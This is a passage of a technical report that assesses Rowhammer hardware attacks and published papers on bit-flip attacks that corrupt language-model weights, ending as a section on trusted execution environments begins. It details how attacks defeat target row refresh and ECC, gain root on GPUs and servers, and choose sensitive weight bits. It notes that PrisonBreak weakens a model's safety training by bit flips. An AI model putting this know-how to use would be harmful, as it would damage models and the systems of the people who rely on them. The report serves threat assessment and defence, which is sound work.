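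Thresholds have fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. Tests cited in *GPUHammer* found thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDisturb*, say that the problem gets worse as memory gets denser, and that keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours. DDR5 may be an exception. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, measured two DDR5 devices and found them about as susceptible as DDR4. That is a small sample, but DDR5 also halves the refresh period, so an attacker has half as long to reach the same threshold.

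### What target row refresh does

Since DDR4, memory makers have built target row refresh (TRR) into their chips. TRR looks for rows with many recent activations and refreshes their neighbours early, but it tracks only a few rows, so it can miss the ones used in a Rowhammer attack. In the Hynix DDR4 server modules that Kamadan and colleagues examined, TRR tracks one suspected row per bank, and only one refresh command in every two or four can act on it. The GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA's workstation cards tracks about 16 rows, but *GPUThor* estimates that it acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals.

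An attacker can therefore activate unrelated rows as decoys, so that the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the aggressor's. Decoys use up some of the activations available in each refresh period. The strongest known attack on GDDR6 activates the aggressor about 110,000 times per period, which is less than a quarter of the total but still about seven times the highest threshold the researchers measured.

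The DDR5 standard also includes refresh management, in which the processor helps determine when the memory chip does extra refreshes. It is optional, and Jattke found that none of the three Intel and AMD processors he tested used it, although the Intel ones had their own Rowhammer defence. A datasheet that mentions TRR or refresh management is therefore weak evidence of protection. Tests of recent attacks on that type of memory matter more, because modules that withstood one generation of attacks have often failed against the next.

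### What an attack needs

The attacker first needs to run code on the machine, but doesn't need special privileges. An ordinary app is enough to attack main memory, and a web page may be too, since *Rowhammer in the Wild* (Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss, 2025) mentions a JavaScript version of the attack that works on current DDR4 systems. To attack a graphics card's memory, the attacker has to run code on the card itself. Someone who can only send prompts cannot control which memory rows the hardware activates or how quickly, and none of the attacks described below works from a prompt.

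The memory must also be susceptible, and the attacker must find out how it is laid out. Programs use virtual addresses, and manufacturers rarely publish which of these end up in neighbouring rows. The usual way to infer the layout is to time memory accesses, but this often fails. For the Skylake and Cascade Lake servers, Kamadan and colleagues found the layout in the Linux source code, where Intel had put it to help with error reports.

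Next, the victim's data has to lie on a weak cell. The positions of weak cells differ from module to module, so the attacker searches their own memory for them and then gets the operating system or driver to put the victim's data there. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues assume that several users take turns on the same card and that the attacker's and the victim's data are in the same bank. A laptop whose owner runs a model and no untrusted software is a poor target compared with a workstation shared by a whole laboratory.

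Finally, the flip must survive any error correction and land on a bit that is useful to the attacker. Many attacks target page tables, the records of which physical memory each program may use, rather than the weights. A flip in the right part of an entry can give a program access to other programs' memory. In the type of entry that *GPUThor* targets, only 25 of the 128 bits are suitable. With that access, the program may gain root, or full control of the operating system, and error correction then no longer protects the weights.

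A device without ECC therefore meets only part of the last condition. Any flip will survive, but the attacker still needs to run code, find weak cells, place the right data in them and flip a useful bit.

### Phones

In 2016, researchers showed that an Android app with no special rights could use Rowhammer to gain root on unmodified phones. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) describe this attack, Drammer, in *FLIPPYRAM*. They also list published bit flips on LPDDR2, LPDDR3, LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X, the low-power memories used in successive generations of phones. The latest work they cite for LPDDR4X is from 2022. *GPUHammer* cites an attack on LPDDR memory that did the hammering from the graphics unit built into an Arm chip instead of the CPU.

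Heckel and colleagues' list does not include LPDDR5, so there is no published bit flip for the memory in recent phones, and no published test that found it resistant. The same is true of the LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X in Jetson Orin boards, the DGX Spark and recent Apple computers. There is some reason to suspect that LPDDR5 is vulnerable, since LPDDR4 has the lowest threshold of the memory types compared in *GPUHammer*, and DDR5, the desktop memory of the same generation as LPDDR5, has proved vulnerable. But each new generation has changed its TRR, and attacks on the old version seldom work on the new one without changes. A threat model should record LPDDR5 as untested.

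### Desktops and laptops

There is much more evidence for PCs. The first study, in 2014, found flips in 110 of 129 modules, though with special test hardware that can hammer harder than an ordinary program. In 2015, researchers flipped bits on 15 of 29 laptops using software alone. DDR4 with TRR did better at first. In 2020, an attack called TRRespass worked on 13 of 42 modules. In 2022, Blacksmith, which searches for access patterns that activate different rows at different rates, flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tried. It produced 550,000 flips per GB on the worst memory. Jattke, who led that work, later showed that such patterns get past TRR with AMD processors as well as Intel ones.

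DDR5 was harder to attack than DDR4. Jattke's group flipped bits on one DDR5 module in 2024, as Heckel and colleagues note, but nobody had used such flips to gain root on a DDR5 desktop until the Phoenix attack in 2025. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Phoenix* that DDR5's TRR had far fewer blind spots than DDR4's, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack has to stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes, which Phoenix did by correcting its timing whenever it slipped. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and gained root in as little as 109 seconds, on what Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes as a standard desktop.

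All 15 modules had on-die ECC. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they had proved that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer". The owner of a DDR5 laptop should therefore not treat on-die ECC as the protection that "ECC memory" refers to in a threat model.

Not every bit flip Phoenix caused was useful to an attacker. Solca (2025), in *Researchers discover critical DDR5 RAM vulnerability codenamed Phoenix that avoids Rowhammer mitigations*, reports that 73 per cent of the modules were open to an attack on cryptographic keys but only 33 per cent to one on `sudo`, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux. Refreshing memory three times as often made success unlikely but reduced speed by 8.4 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. All the modules came from SK Hynix, which SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer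 Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* describes as the largest DRAM manufacturer. There is little evidence about other makers' DDR5. Kamadan and colleagues mention flips on some Samsung modules but say that no one had studied them systematically.

Laboratory results show what a determined researcher can do with a few machines, whereas *FLIPPYRAM* measured how often the attack works on machines that nobody has prepared. Heckel and colleagues distributed a fully automatic test on USB sticks and online, and volunteers ran it between December 2024 and June 2025. The test used five tools to work out the memory layout and seven to hammer the memory. It found bit flips in 126 of 1,006 sets of results (12.5 per cent) and on 93 of the 822 separate machines.

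Most failures are weak evidence about the memory itself, because the tools worked out the layout in only 453 cases. They found flips in 28 per cent of those. The study also left out the main tool for AMD processors, and the researchers suspect that it underestimates how vulnerable DDR5 is. On the other hand, every tool that worked well on DDR4 needed memory in blocks of 1 GB. The test set these up itself, but a program without special rights usually can't get them. The volunteers picked up USB sticks at security conferences, so their machines may not be typical.

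An attacker who writes malware for thousands of unknown PCs faces odds like those in *FLIPPYRAM*. The Blacksmith and Phoenix figures are the better guide if the attacker wants to damage the model on one particular workstation, because he can buy the same workstation and memory to practise on.

### Graphics cards

Until 2025 nobody had shown Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, where most workstations keep their models. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues searched four memory banks of an RTX A6000 with ECC off and found eight bit flips. In each of five image classifiers, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight was enough to cut accuracy by between 56 and 80 per cent. These results don't establish whether a language model is as fragile.

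Three more attacks on the same card followed in 2026, and then *GPUThor*, which shares several authors with *GPUHammer*. The figures below are from *GPUThor*, all with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
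| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The first four attacks used most of their activations on decoys. GPUThor concentrates on the aggressor and uses the long gaps between TRR's interventions, much as Blacksmith did on DDR4. When Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor and the older attack on the same card, GPUThor produced 2,602 times more flips on the A6000 and 143 times more on the A5000, which was already fairly vulnerable. Their headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the older attack on the A6000. They also extrapolated their figures per GB from four banks, between 1 and 2 per cent of each card's memory, though the banks they compared were reasonably similar.

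At these densities, GPUHammer could flip about 130 bits in the 8.1 GB that the eight-bit Llama-3-8B occupies on an A6000, and GPUThor could flip about 900,000. Even the larger figure is only one bit in 75,000, so an attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a particular weight has to move the model around in memory until that bit lies on a weak cell. An attacker who only wants to damage the model at random has a much easier job.

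Getting control of the computer also became far quicker. GDDRHammer and GeForge had gained root through a card's page tables, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a graphics card or other device can reach. GPUBreach gained root with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues needed 21.9 hours on the A6000 when they used GPUBreach's method with GPUHammer's flips, and they spent nearly all of that time finding a suitable flip. With GPUThor, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes.

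GPUThor produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, an RTX 4090, an A30 or any of the newer Ada-generation workstation and data-centre cards that the researchers rented. The laptop 3080 and the A10 use the same GPU designs as the vulnerable cards, so the name of the GPU is not enough to judge by. The make and version of the memory chips may matter more. The A6000 had Samsung memory, but the researchers could not identify the chips on the rented cards. They suggest that the resistant cards may have a different TRR that a better attack could still defeat, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

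### ECC on servers

Servers can be vulnerable to bit flips even when they have the ECC that edge devices lack. In 2019 an attack called ECCploit flipped bits on servers with DDR3 memory and ECC. It involved working out the error-correcting code and then finding combinations of flips that the code would handle wrongly. Another attack, RAMBleed, used Rowhammer to read another program's data even when ECC corrected the flipped bits, so ECC doesn't reliably keep data secret from an attacker whose only tool is Rowhammer.

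Those servers had no TRR. Kamadan and colleagues attacked DDR4 servers, which have both defences. Using special test hardware, they flipped bits on all 30 Hynix server modules they had collected, which were made between 2017 and 2022. On a real server, 24 of the 30 were susceptible. The other six had a newer TRR that was harder to bypass.

The figure of 24 comes from tests with ECC disabled, so it overstates the number at risk in normal use. Kamadan and colleagues also counted the combinations of flips that would defeat the ECC. The ECC doesn't detect certain sets of four flips, but these were rare, with modules averaging less than one per GB. Pairs of flips that cause a wrong correction were far more common. Of the 24 modules, 19 had roughly 3,000 to 8,500 such pairs per GB, and the other five had almost none.

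They then restored the default settings, with ECC on, and ran the full attack ten times on one type of module. The attack took about 2.5 hours on average to cause a bit change visible to ordinary software, and the server didn't crash. With a benchmark running at the same time, the average rose to 10.4 hours and five of the ten runs crashed the server. The researchers used the flips to alter a cryptographic key, after which the server accepted forged signatures. They did not try the attack on a model. When the researchers reported the problem to Intel, the company considered it out of scope.

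The tests used a Xeon W-3235, a processor from Intel's workstation range. A workstation with the same memory is therefore as exposed as the server and has the same protection.

### ECC on a workstation card

Lin and colleagues did two kinds of test for *GPUThor*. In the first, they turned ECC off and counted how often flips fell too close together for ECC to repair. Across 16 banks on four cards, they found 387 blocks of 16 bytes with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triples. The cards produced about 189,000 flips, so by a rough count ECC would have repaired more than 99 per cent of them.

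The researchers ran the second test on their own A6000 with ECC on. In four banks the card reported 94 uncorrectable errors, about one for every hour of hammering. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000. Each error stops every program on the card, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to take the model out of service. On a cloud machine that takes about 20 minutes to recover from each error, they calculate that the card would be unavailable 22.7 per cent of the time. A card in an unattended office would be out of use until someone came to reset it.

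One flip did not stop anything. Three bits had changed in a single block, but the card treated this as an ordinary one-bit error and changed a fourth bit while "correcting" it. SECDED allows this failure in theory.

The test also gives evidence about how the check bits are laid out on these cards. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw two flips in the same 32 bytes both repaired, and concluded that each 16-byte half has its own byte of check bits. By the arithmetic given earlier, one byte is too little to detect every double flip in 16 bytes. No double flip went undetected in this test, but some combinations probably could.

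The researchers still gained root with ECC on. The triple flip was enough even with the IOMMU on, because the program kept running. The detected errors were harder to use because the card shuts down the programs on it, but this takes about ten milliseconds, during which a program can still use the damaged page table. Using them this way worked on computers with the IOMMU off, which Lin and colleagues say is common on Ubuntu. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 fell on suitable bits.

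The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. It also assumed that nobody else was using the card, which makes the layout of its memory easy to predict. Many workstations that run a language model for one person meet this condition, although the attacker still has to get a program onto the card.

### How far the results reach

The successful attacks on ECC were on two generations of Intel servers with Hynix DDR4, an older group of DDR3 servers, and one workstation card with Samsung GDDR6. The DDR5 result covers one maker and on-die ECC, not the side-band ECC of DDR5 servers. In every case the attacker was already running code on the machine. Kamadan and colleagues also had to study each module, because the weak cells are in different places in each one.

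Nobody in these studies flipped bits on a data-centre graphics card with HBM, the stacked memory used on cards such as the A100 and H100. The A30 was the only HBM card tried with GPUThor, and it showed no flips. *GPUHammer* cites tests with special hardware that flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, but no ordinary program has yet done so on a data-centre HBM card. On this point, the evidence favours a large server over a workstation. The A100 and its successors can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects, so one customer's attack need not stop everyone else's work. That does not help with a triple flip that the card treats as a corrected error.

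### What ECC buys

The A6000 allows the most direct comparison because Lin and colleagues attacked it with ECC off and on. The full attack took 1.1 minutes to gain root access without ECC and four days with it, about 5,000 times as long. ECC corrected almost every flip, and most of the rest crashed the card.

ECC also makes an attack visible. The server that Kamadan and colleagues attacked recorded the errors it corrected, even in runs that never crashed. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, however, the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising, and the card counts a triple flip it misjudges as a successful repair. A machine without system-level ECC usually keeps no such record, so the first sign of a flipped weight may be a strange answer from the model.

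The threat model should therefore record that ECC makes a successful Rowhammer attack by an unprivileged program slower, less likely and easier to notice. ECC supports a claim that the weights are safe from Rowhammer only if the other conditions for an attack are also missing, for instance because no untrusted program can run on the machine.

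## Reading claims about bit-flip attacks on language models

Rowhammer researchers start with a memory chip and find out which bits they can flip. Most papers on bit-flip attacks against language models instead assume that an attacker can flip any bit, and look for the few that would do the most damage. Such a paper can report that 50 flips ruin a model even if nobody flipped a bit in a memory chip to test it.

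### How much one bit can change a weight

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on the number format and which bit is flipped. BF16, a common 16-bit floating-point format, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. For a weight of 0.02, flipping the sign bit gives −0.02, and flipping the last mantissa bit changes the value by less than 1 per cent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>, to about 6.8 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

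That last flip produces infinity only when the weight is exactly 1 or −1, although Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, describe its result as infinity. Most weights are smaller and become enormous but finite numbers, which can still overflow in the next calculation. When Guo and colleagues chose flips with an older method that ignores this problem, the first flip stopped the program with an error in all three of their models. They then allowed only flips that kept a weight within the original range of its layer. A crash is enough for an attacker who wants to take the model out of service, but one who wants wrong answers has to choose a flip that changes the weight less.

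Eight-bit integers (INT8) behave differently. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, give the formula that links a weight *w* to its eight stored bits, *b*<sub>7</sub> to *b*<sub>0</sub>, where the step size Δ is the scale from the quantization formula given earlier:

*w*/Δ = −128*b*<sub>7</sub> + 64*b*<sub>6</sub> + 32*b*<sub>5</sub> + … + 2*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>0</sub>.

The step size is the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.5, the step is about 0.004, and a weight of 0.02 becomes the integer 5, or 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight becomes −0.48. That is a large change for one weight, but the new value is no larger in magnitude than the layer's largest weight.

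In four-bit formats, the top bit may not be the dangerous one to flip. Xu and colleagues, whose SilentStriker attack assumes an edge device without ECC, tested the FP4 format, in which 0000 stands for zero. Flipping its top bit gives −0, which changes nothing, while flipping one of the other bits gives 8 (before scaling). In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 flips of top bits did no noticeable damage, but 40 flips did when the researchers chose the bit that changed each weight most.

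The limit on INT8 and FP4 applies only to the stored weights. A quantized model also stores its step sizes, usually as floating-point numbers, and a flip in a step size changes every weight that shares it.

### Why a few flips can be enough

A model multiplies each weight by an input from the previous layer, and some inputs are far larger than the rest. A wrong weight multiplied by a large input adds a large error, which later layers pass on. The error recurs with every token, and the model then takes its own faulty output as input as it continues. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ghosting Your LLM*, used this effect to find sensitive weights. They scored each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, then tried bit flips among the highest-scoring weights.

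They measured the damage by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the token that actually comes at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

In an INT8 version of Llama-2-7B, flipping one chosen bit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12 to 1,493. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The same flip reduced accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 41 to 23 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

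Almalky and colleagues also tried up to 100 rounds of random flips on the same model without harming it, even when they confined the flips to its most sensitive layer. So the model tolerates most flips, but a few of its bits are critical. Their random test covered only INT8, however. In a 16-bit floating-point model, one random flip in 16 hits a top exponent bit, so random flips are probably much more dangerous there.

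GenBFA, an earlier attack that several of these papers use for comparison, also needed very few flips. Xu and colleagues report that three flips in Llama-3-8B cut its MMLU accuracy from 67 per cent to zero and raised its perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000. Accuracy fell below chance because the model produced gibberish instead of choosing an answer, which anyone using it would notice at once.

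### What SilentStriker tested

Xu and colleagues wanted an attack that the user would not notice, in which the model writes readable text but gets the answers wrong. The usual way to make a model answer wrongly is to lower the probability of the correct text, but this raises perplexity and leads to gibberish. They instead searched for bit flips that made the important words of a correct answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas", less likely, while penalising any rise in perplexity. Two simple questions were enough to guide the search.

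The tests covered five open models with 3 to 32 billion weights: two Llama models, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model got 50 flips in its INT8 version and 100 in its FP4 version. In the main example, 50 flips to the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7 to 7.6 per cent. Most of the drop came within the first 20 flips. The other four INT8 models ended between 0 and 12.3 per cent.

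The paper's introduction reports that the naturalness of the Llama model's answers fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The results tables give 63.0 for SilentStriker and 61.1 for a different attack, so the introduction's figure probably comes from the wrong row. The error slightly understates how well SilentStriker preserved naturalness.

The scale itself is a bigger problem, because GPT-4o awarded the scores under instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether an answer was true or coherent. One of the examples it received gave a score of 60 to "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21". A model that scores 61 or 63 may therefore be writing text that no user would accept. The unattacked Llama model scored only 66 on this test, so its score had little room to fall before reaching that of the nonsense example. The DeepSeek model fell from 91.2 to 60.8.

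The sample answers are also mixed. The damaged model gave Thomas Jefferson as the first president of the United States, which a careless reader might believe. When asked to translate a sentence about booking a flight to Paris, it began, "I am 73 years old, and I have always wanted to fly to France". Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 60.4 in INT8 and from 20.7 to 152.9 in FP4. Almalky and colleagues treat perplexity above 100 as a failure to produce coherent text, though their test conditions were not identical. SilentStriker probably evades a filter that looks for gibberish, but a person would often find the damaged model's answers odd.

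Xu and colleagues cite no source for the statement that edge devices usually lack ECC. They cite a 2019 review and Drammer, the 2016 attack on Android phones, for the claim that Rowhammer works on such devices. They cite two more works from 2016 to support the assumption that the attacker can flip exactly the bits he wants. Drammer gave an app control of the phone by flipping bits in page tables, which is a different task from flipping 50 chosen bits in a model.

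Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on five Nvidia A100 cards, which are data-centre hardware with ECC and HBM memory. Such hardware is reasonable for finding sensitive bits, since a real attacker could also search on a rented server and attack the edge device later. But they only changed the weights in software and measured the results, and the paper reports no flip in any memory chip and no test on an edge device. The drop from 65.7 to 7.6 per cent is good evidence about the model, but the paper adds nothing to what was already known about phones or laptops.

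Xu and colleagues left open whether their attack works on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Software may move the unused weights in and out of memory, which makes them hard for an attacker to find and may undo a flip. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) has since targeted such models with flips meant to make them generate text endlessly. Yan and colleagues also attacked one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and needed only two flips. They changed weights in the output layer, which the model uses for every token, so they did not have to deal with weights being moved.

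### Four other papers

The table compares SilentStriker with four papers from 2025 and 2026. "Software" means that the researchers changed the stored numbers directly.

| Paper | Hardware premise | Evidence given for it | Attacker's knowledge | Flips | Physical or software | Test platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Edge device without ECC | None for the missing ECC; older Rowhammer studies, one of them on phones | Architecture and all weights | 50 (INT8), 100 (FP4) | Software | Five A100 cards |
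| Guo and colleagues | Attacker's program on the victim's machine | Published attacks on DDR4 and DDR5; own scan of a DDR3 PC | Architecture and all weights | 3 to 14 | Software for the effects on models; physical for the scan | Two A100 cards; the DDR3 PC |
| Yan and colleagues | Server shared by cloud customers | Published attacks on main memory and graphics cards | Architecture and all weights | 1 to 4 | Software | RTX 3090, A40 and RTX A6000 cards |
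| Almalky and colleagues | Shared machine, mainly in the cloud | Published Rowhammer attacks | A copy of the model, but none of the victim's data | 1 to 6 | Software | Not stated |
| *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* | Shared cloud machine that the attacker can log in to | Own experiment | Positions of the sensitive bits | 1 to 3 | Physical, by the paper's account | Two linked computers; memory type not given |

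Only SilentStriker bases its threat model on an edge device. The other four assume the attacker shares a machine with the victim, which is more common in a data centre than on a phone.

The flip counts are not directly comparable because the papers define success differently. Yan and colleagues aimed to waste computing time by making the model less likely to end its answer. One flip made Llama-3-8B run to the limit of 2,048 tokens on all 100 test prompts, up from an average of 260. On a phone this would drain the battery and keep the user waiting. More random sampling weakened the effect, with 71 per cent of answers reaching the limit at the most random setting tested.

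Guo and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to just two questions, about the first American president and the highest mountain, without affecting anything else. The attack took three bit flips on Qwen3-8B in BF16 and four in INT8. They describe performance on other tasks as very high, but their main table has no figures for the undamaged models. Xu and colleagues measured 74.8 per cent for the undamaged INT8 Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and Guo and colleagues report 36 per cent after their attack. The two papers may have run the test differently, since some of the damaged models do better on other tests than Xu and colleagues' undamaged ones. Still, a gap this large suggests that the attack damaged more than the two targeted answers.

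Comparison tables in these papers need checking against the work they cite. Guo and colleagues list SilentStriker as using 50 bit flips on four-bit models, but it used 100, and they appear to have swapped its INT8 and FP4 results.

Their hardware evidence is a scan of an old desktop PC with a Core i7-3770 processor and 8 GB of DDR3. The scan found 5,490,033 bits that Rowhammer could flip, about half from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. They explain how an attacker would place the weights in such cells, but report no accuracy figures from a model damaged in this way. Such a test would have been difficult on this PC, because even the smallest of the three models takes up about 8 GB in INT8, which leaves almost nothing for the operating system. They also tested a DDR4 module, but give no result for it.

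Yan and colleagues had better hardware for a physical test, because one of their cards was an RTX A6000, the same card that GPUHammer and GPUThor attacked. They used it only to run the models. They also cite research showing flips in HBM as evidence that an attacker needs no physical access, although so far those flips have needed special test equipment.

Almalky and colleagues reduce the memory needed to search for bits to flip. They estimate that methods that trace how each weight affects the result need about 68 GB for Llama-3-8B, while theirs needs around a tenth of that. They also argue that the same positions stay sensitive after an organisation fine-tunes the model on its own data. Their main experiments don't test this, because those experiments run the same models on different benchmarks. If this is true, an attacker who has the public version of a model knows enough to attack a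 private variant.

Flipping the chosen bits in memory is harder than finding them. The search took Yan and colleagues about two hours per flip on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, and Guo and colleagues about seven or eight minutes on their A100s.

### A claim of physical flips

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* is the only one of the five papers that claims to have used Rowhammer to damage a running language model, a four-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It reports that flipping one chosen bit took as little as 31.7 seconds and that accuracy fell from 73.5 per cent to zero. If this is right, the gap between sensitivity studies and real attacks is much smaller than the other four papers suggest.

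Some of the figures, however, are hard to reconcile with Rowhammer. The paper defines the attack rate as memory accesses per unit of time and gives a maximum of about 481 a second. At that rate, only 31 accesses would fit between two refreshes of a DDR4 row, but the lowest number needed to flip a bit in the tests cited earlier was 4,800. Dividing the paper's count of flips by the rate gives 72 to 82 seconds for every run, so the rate may mean flips per second. In that case, a single bit would have flipped 35,460 times in just over a minute. This is hard to explain because a flipped cell stays flipped until a program writes to it, and the attack as described only reads.

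The paper also assumes an attacker without administrator rights. Yet one of its methods for locating the weights in physical memory involves loading a module into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally requires those rights. An attacker who has them can overwrite the weights directly. A threat model should not rely on this result until someone repeats it on a stated type of memory.

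Other physical attacks on language models may exist. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists two attacks, PrisonBreak and CacheTrap, as Rowhammer on a graphics card. PrisonBreak weakens a model's safety training with a few bit flips, and CacheTrap changes one bit in the key-value cache. The paper's own experiments also targeted the cache, but they flipped bits in software.

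### From chosen bits to flippable cells

The graphics-card results in the previous section give a rough idea of how likely it is that an attacker can flip the bits he wants. One GB holds about 8.6 billion bits. GPUHammer found the equivalent of 16 flips per GB on an RTX A6000 with ECC off, or about one bit in 540 million. GPUThor found 114,488 flips per GB on the same card, or about one bit in 75,000.

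Suppose that an attacker has chosen 50 bits, as in SilentStriker's INT8 test, and the model sits wherever the system happened to put it. The number of chosen bits that lie on flippable cells is, on average,

50 ÷ 540,000,000 ≈ 0.0000001 with GPUHammer's flips, and

50 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 0.0007 with GPUThor's.

So even with the stronger attack, the chance that at least one of the 50 bits is flippable is less than 1 in 1,000. The chance that all of them are is about 1 in 10<sup>244</sup>. If an attack needs only one particular bit, the chance that this bit is flippable is 1 in 75,000.

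This calculation assumes that flippable cells are spread evenly over the memory and that their positions are unrelated to those of the chosen bits. Real flippable cells form clusters, and the researchers extrapolated both densities from a few banks. Clusters don't change the average number of hits if the model's position is random, but they make several hits together more likely. The calculation also ignores that many cells flip only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0, which roughly halves the odds.

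The attacker therefore has to do better than chance, for example by controlling where the weights go in memory. An operating system places memory in blocks called pages, often of 4 KB. An attacker who can choose the page needs one with a flippable cell at the right position. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, or about 12.6 million 4 KB pages. With GPUThor's density, around 170 of them would have a flippable cell in any given position, and perhaps half of those would flip in the right direction. With GPUHammer's density the average is 0.02, so an attacker would usually find no suitable page on the whole card. Page size can matter as much as the quality of the attack. Graphics drivers often use 2 MB pages, which leave only about 25,000 to choose from, and even GPUThor's density would then give less than one suitable page on average.

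An attacker can instead start from the flippable cells and look for a harmful bit among them. By the earlier estimate, an eight-bit Llama-3-8B contains about 130 bits that GPUHammer could flip and 900,000 that GPUThor could. Almalky and colleagues' random flips suggest that the 130 might well include nothing useful. But if only one bit in 100,000 were harmful, the 900,000 would include nine. The researchers looked for the most sensitive bits and didn't estimate how many bits are harmful, so nobody can say how realistic that rate is. There are at least some harmful bits outside the output layer. When Guo and colleagues ruled out flips in that layer of Qwen3-8B, they still found flips that worked, though they needed 17 instead of three in INT8.

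An attack that targets only a small set of weights has fewer flippable bits to choose from. Yan and colleagues' flips are all in the weights that determine when an answer ends. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 of these weights, or 32,768 bits in INT8. Even at GPUThor's density of flippable bits, fewer than one of those bits would be flippable on average.

In unquantized 16-bit form, the same Llama model fills 16 GB and would cover about 250 flippable bits even at GPUHammer's density. About 16 of these would be top exponent bits, some of which would flip in the harmful direction. Those flips might be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to fail, but one who wants false answers in fluent English would need far better control of the flips.

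An attacker who gains access to other programs' memory through a page table can change any 50 bits of the model with ordinary writes, which need no weak cells and which ECC does not detect. The sensitivity studies describe what such an attacker could do with very small changes, but the same attacker could also replace the whole model.

### What the sensitivity studies are for

Flipping bits in software is a defensible way to study these attacks. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* treats software studies and physical attacks as complementary. Software studies measure how vulnerable a model is when the attacker can flip any bit, which gives a worst case that does not depend on one brand of memory. They are also the only practical way to compare ten models or three number formats, since a physical attack on each would take months.

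They can add that hardware attacks improve. Guo and colleagues cite successful attacks on ECC, target row refresh and DDR5, and conclude that Rowhammer is still a realistic threat to language models. The graphics-card results support this conclusion, since the density of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold between GPUHammer and GPUThor. An assessor who had dismissed SilentStriker in 2025 because 16 flips per GB were too few would have had to reconsider a year later.

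This defence works well for someone designing a model or number format that will be in use for years. It is weaker when a paper concludes that today's edge devices are at risk, because progress against an A6000 is little evidence about a phone with LPDDR5, on which nobody has published a flip. It also doesn't justify a false premise. If the device has working ECC, the attacker's odds are much worse than in any of these calculations.

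### Questions to ask of a claim

Some questions establish whether a model is sensitive to the flips:

- What did the researchers count as success? Gibberish, endless answers and one false fact are different kinds of harm, and a "natural" answer may only be natural by a lenient score.
- What happened with the same number of random flips? Without that comparison, a low flip count says little about ordinary memory errors.
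- Did they test the version that will run on the device? A bit that matters in a BF16 file may have no counterpart in a four-bit one.
- Could they choose from all bits, or only from those that some real memory can flip?

Others establish whether someone could attack the device:

- Did anyone flip a bit in a memory chip, and did the model then misbehave on that machine? A list of flippable cells covers only the first half.
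- Is that memory of the same type as the device's, with the same ECC setting? A citation to an attack on DDR3 does not answer this for LPDDR5.
- How does the attacker get a program onto the device, and how does he bring the weights onto weak cells?
- Would the rights he needs let him overwrite the weights anyway? If so, Rowhammer is not the main threat.
- How long does the damage last? Reloading the model from disk normally restores the weights, but Yan and colleagues note that the operating system may keep the damaged copy in memory and hand it to the program again.

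For an INT8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a laptop with DDR5, the answers might lead to this entry: "In software tests, fifty chosen bit flips ruined this model's answers. Researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 from one manufacturer. No published test has combined the two, and the attack would need a hostile program on the laptop."

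## Finding out which trusted execution environment a device has

Unlike ECC, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect against an attacker who has taken over the operating system. Almost every phone and most recent servers have one, but the designs isolate different things, and few TEEs on edge devices have room for a language model.

### What each design isolates

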